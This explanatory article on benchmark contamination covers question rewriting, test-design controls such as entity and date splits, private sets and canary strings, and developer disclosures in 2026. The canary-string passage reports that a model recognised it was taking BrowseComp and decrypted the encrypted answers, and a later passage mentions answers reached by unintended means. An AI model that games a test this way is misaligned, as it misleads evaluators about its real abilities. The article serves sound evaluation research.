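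Evaluators can also rewrite a question so that its answer changes but its difficulty does not. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, after finding most of its question-answer pairs in the training text for Mythos Preview. The company changed the question or image by hand for 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions, and Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much to its model's score. The result is evidence against a large effect, but the new versions were probably a little easier, since all three models improved, and that could hide a few points of inflation.

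Some tests cannot be rewritten this way. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on exams and textbooks, in its training data. Too few of the questions had variants of equal difficulty, so the company left the test out of its report. Rewriting a factual question can also change its difficulty. An evaluator could ask who played the band's manager in the Pink Floyd film instead of who played Pink, but fewer web pages mention that role, so a closed-book model would probably answer the new question correctly less often.

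### Controls built into a test

The makers of a test can limit overlap from the start. Each method has a price and a typical way of failing.

| Control | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split by entity | Makers must drop some questions that link two entities | One entity appears under two names, or pretraining text covers it anyway |
| Split by date | Fewer pages cover recent facts | A model's training data runs past the date |
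| Private test set | Outsiders cannot look for errors | Testing a hosted model shows its developer the questions |
| Encrypted file or canary string | Very little | Someone posts an unprotected copy, or a developer ignores the marker |
| Refreshed test | Constant writing and checking | Scores from different editions are not comparable |
| Control test from the same field | A second test to run | The second test is contaminated, too hard or unrelated |

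Splitting by entity means putting all the questions about a person, place or thing in either the training set or the test set. This removes almost every repeat, because a paraphrase normally mentions the same entity. It also changes what the test measures, since every test question is now about an entity absent from the training questions. Retrieval helped most with such questions in Liu and colleagues' study, so an entity split would favour retrieval systems more than a random split with the repeats removed.

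A split by date keeps the repeats that a system would receive in real use, because people keep asking old questions. It protects against contamination only if the model's training data ends before the test period. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 mathematics problems from ArXivMath, drawn from research abstracts posted in June 2026. The model scored 91.3% without tools. Its training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic says it has not checked for overlap and cannot rule out some contamination.

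Private test sets can protect a score from a developer's own mistakes. Anthropic originally wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the only data it had trained on from the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 was the public training set. In November 2025 it corrected the card, because it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that included the public test set. It also replaced a chart of public-test scores with results from a semi-private set on which the model had not trained.

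The drawback of keeping questions private is that outsiders cannot find the faulty ones, and many questions turn out to be faulty when someone examines them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that widely used programming benchmark as increasingly contaminated. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 1,865 tasks divided among public, held-out and commercial code, according to the software company Tessl. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken, so replacing a contaminated benchmark can introduce new errors.

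A canary string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the test leave it in place. A filter that looks for the questions themselves would be safer. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* quotes a commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini and says that Google filters out benchmark questions whether or not a canary is present. This claim rests on one person's word, and such a filter would still have trouble detecting paraphrases. Encrypting a test's answers protects them less now that agents have improved. According to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of an Anthropic post, the model worked out in two runs that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

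Refreshed tests replace or update their content. LiveBench adds questions based on recent material, while FreshQA keeps its questions and updates the answers. Refreshing a test can take a lot of work. For *LiveBrowseComp*, three people tried to solve each question within 30 minutes, and the team kept it only if all three failed. This check alone would have taken about 500 hours for the 335 remaining questions if everyone used the full time, and the team would have to repeat it for every new edition.

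Keeping old editions, as the LiveBrowseComp team does, lets others reproduce a result but does not make scores from different editions comparable. To compare them, the evaluator would have to run the older models on the new questions, and companies may have withdrawn those models. Anthropic had to replace Gemini 3 Pro, the original grader for DRACO, a test of research reports, because it was no longer available. The choice of grader can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, so Anthropic warns against comparing its results with the original ones. Spiesberger and colleagues mention the option of drawing each edition at random from a growing pool of questions. Scores would remain roughly comparable as long as the new questions were about as hard as the old ones.

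They also recommend reporting a control test from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a developer's score rises on the main test but not on the control, the model may have learned the main test without improving at the skill it measures. Choosing a control is hard, and their own controls for MuSR and ZebraLogic were poorly matched. For Natural Questions, an obvious control is the EfficientQA competition's question set, which was collected slightly later using the same method. However, those questions have been online for several years and may also have entered training data.

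### What developers disclosed in 2026

Spiesberger and colleagues note that reports on newer models tend either not to describe how developers filtered out test items or to refer readers to an older report.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview refers to the Opus 4.5 card for its filtering method, but it also includes a detailed check of three SWE-bench tests. Another Claude model compared each attempted solution with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the attempt was memorised. If any attempt by any of the models looked memorised, Anthropic removed that problem for all of them and recalculated the scores. At its reference threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each test. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, originally 10 to 24 points depending on the test, shrank by at most 3.5 points.

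This is close to the procedure recommended above. Anthropic scores all the models on the same problems and shows the results at every threshold, along with the number of problems left, so a reader can work out the score on the removed problems. Long code can contain recognisable copied details, but the method would not work for short factual answers, because "Bob Geldof" looks the same whether a model memorised the question or learned about the film.

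The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers contamination under individual tests, such as ArXivMath and Humanity's Last Exam, rather than in a separate section. Anthropic has also corrected published scores. In March 2026, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's best single-agent BrowseComp score from 74.72% to 74.01% because a better detector had found nine more answers reached by unintended means.

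For IronLLM, Yang and colleagues report their detection thresholds and the scores on eight tests before and after cleaning, but not how many items they removed. Without that number, a reader cannot calculate the score on the flagged items or a standard error, or tell whether the 2.3-point rise on MBPP is more than noise.

### Scoring for users who repeat questions

Where users repeat questions, deleting the repeats from a test makes the score a worse prediction of how the system will perform in use. If the repeats stay in, however, the total score depends on how many the test happens to contain. Stored answers also go out of date. A model that memorised last year's corporate tax rate will keep giving it after the rate changes.

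With separate scores for the two subsets, an evaluator can estimate performance at any rate of repetition. If *w* is the share of repeats among the questions that users really ask, the expected score is

n + w · (r − n)

In the invented example, overall accuracy in percent is 15 + 65*w* for the closed-book system and 40 + 30*w* for the retrieval system, where *w* is the share of questions that are repeats. The closed-book system would therefore give more correct answers only if more than about 71% of questions were repeats. On Chatbot Arena, 7.3% of one month's prompts appeared again word for word the next month. Counting paraphrases would raise that figure, possibly by a lot, and the rate would be higher for a service that handles a narrow range of questions.

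A developer could also combine the two systems, using stored answers for questions that closely match a training question and searching for the rest. If the matching were perfect, the combination would score 80% on repeats and 40% on new questions. Its score on the original test would be 52%, 3 points more than retrieval alone.
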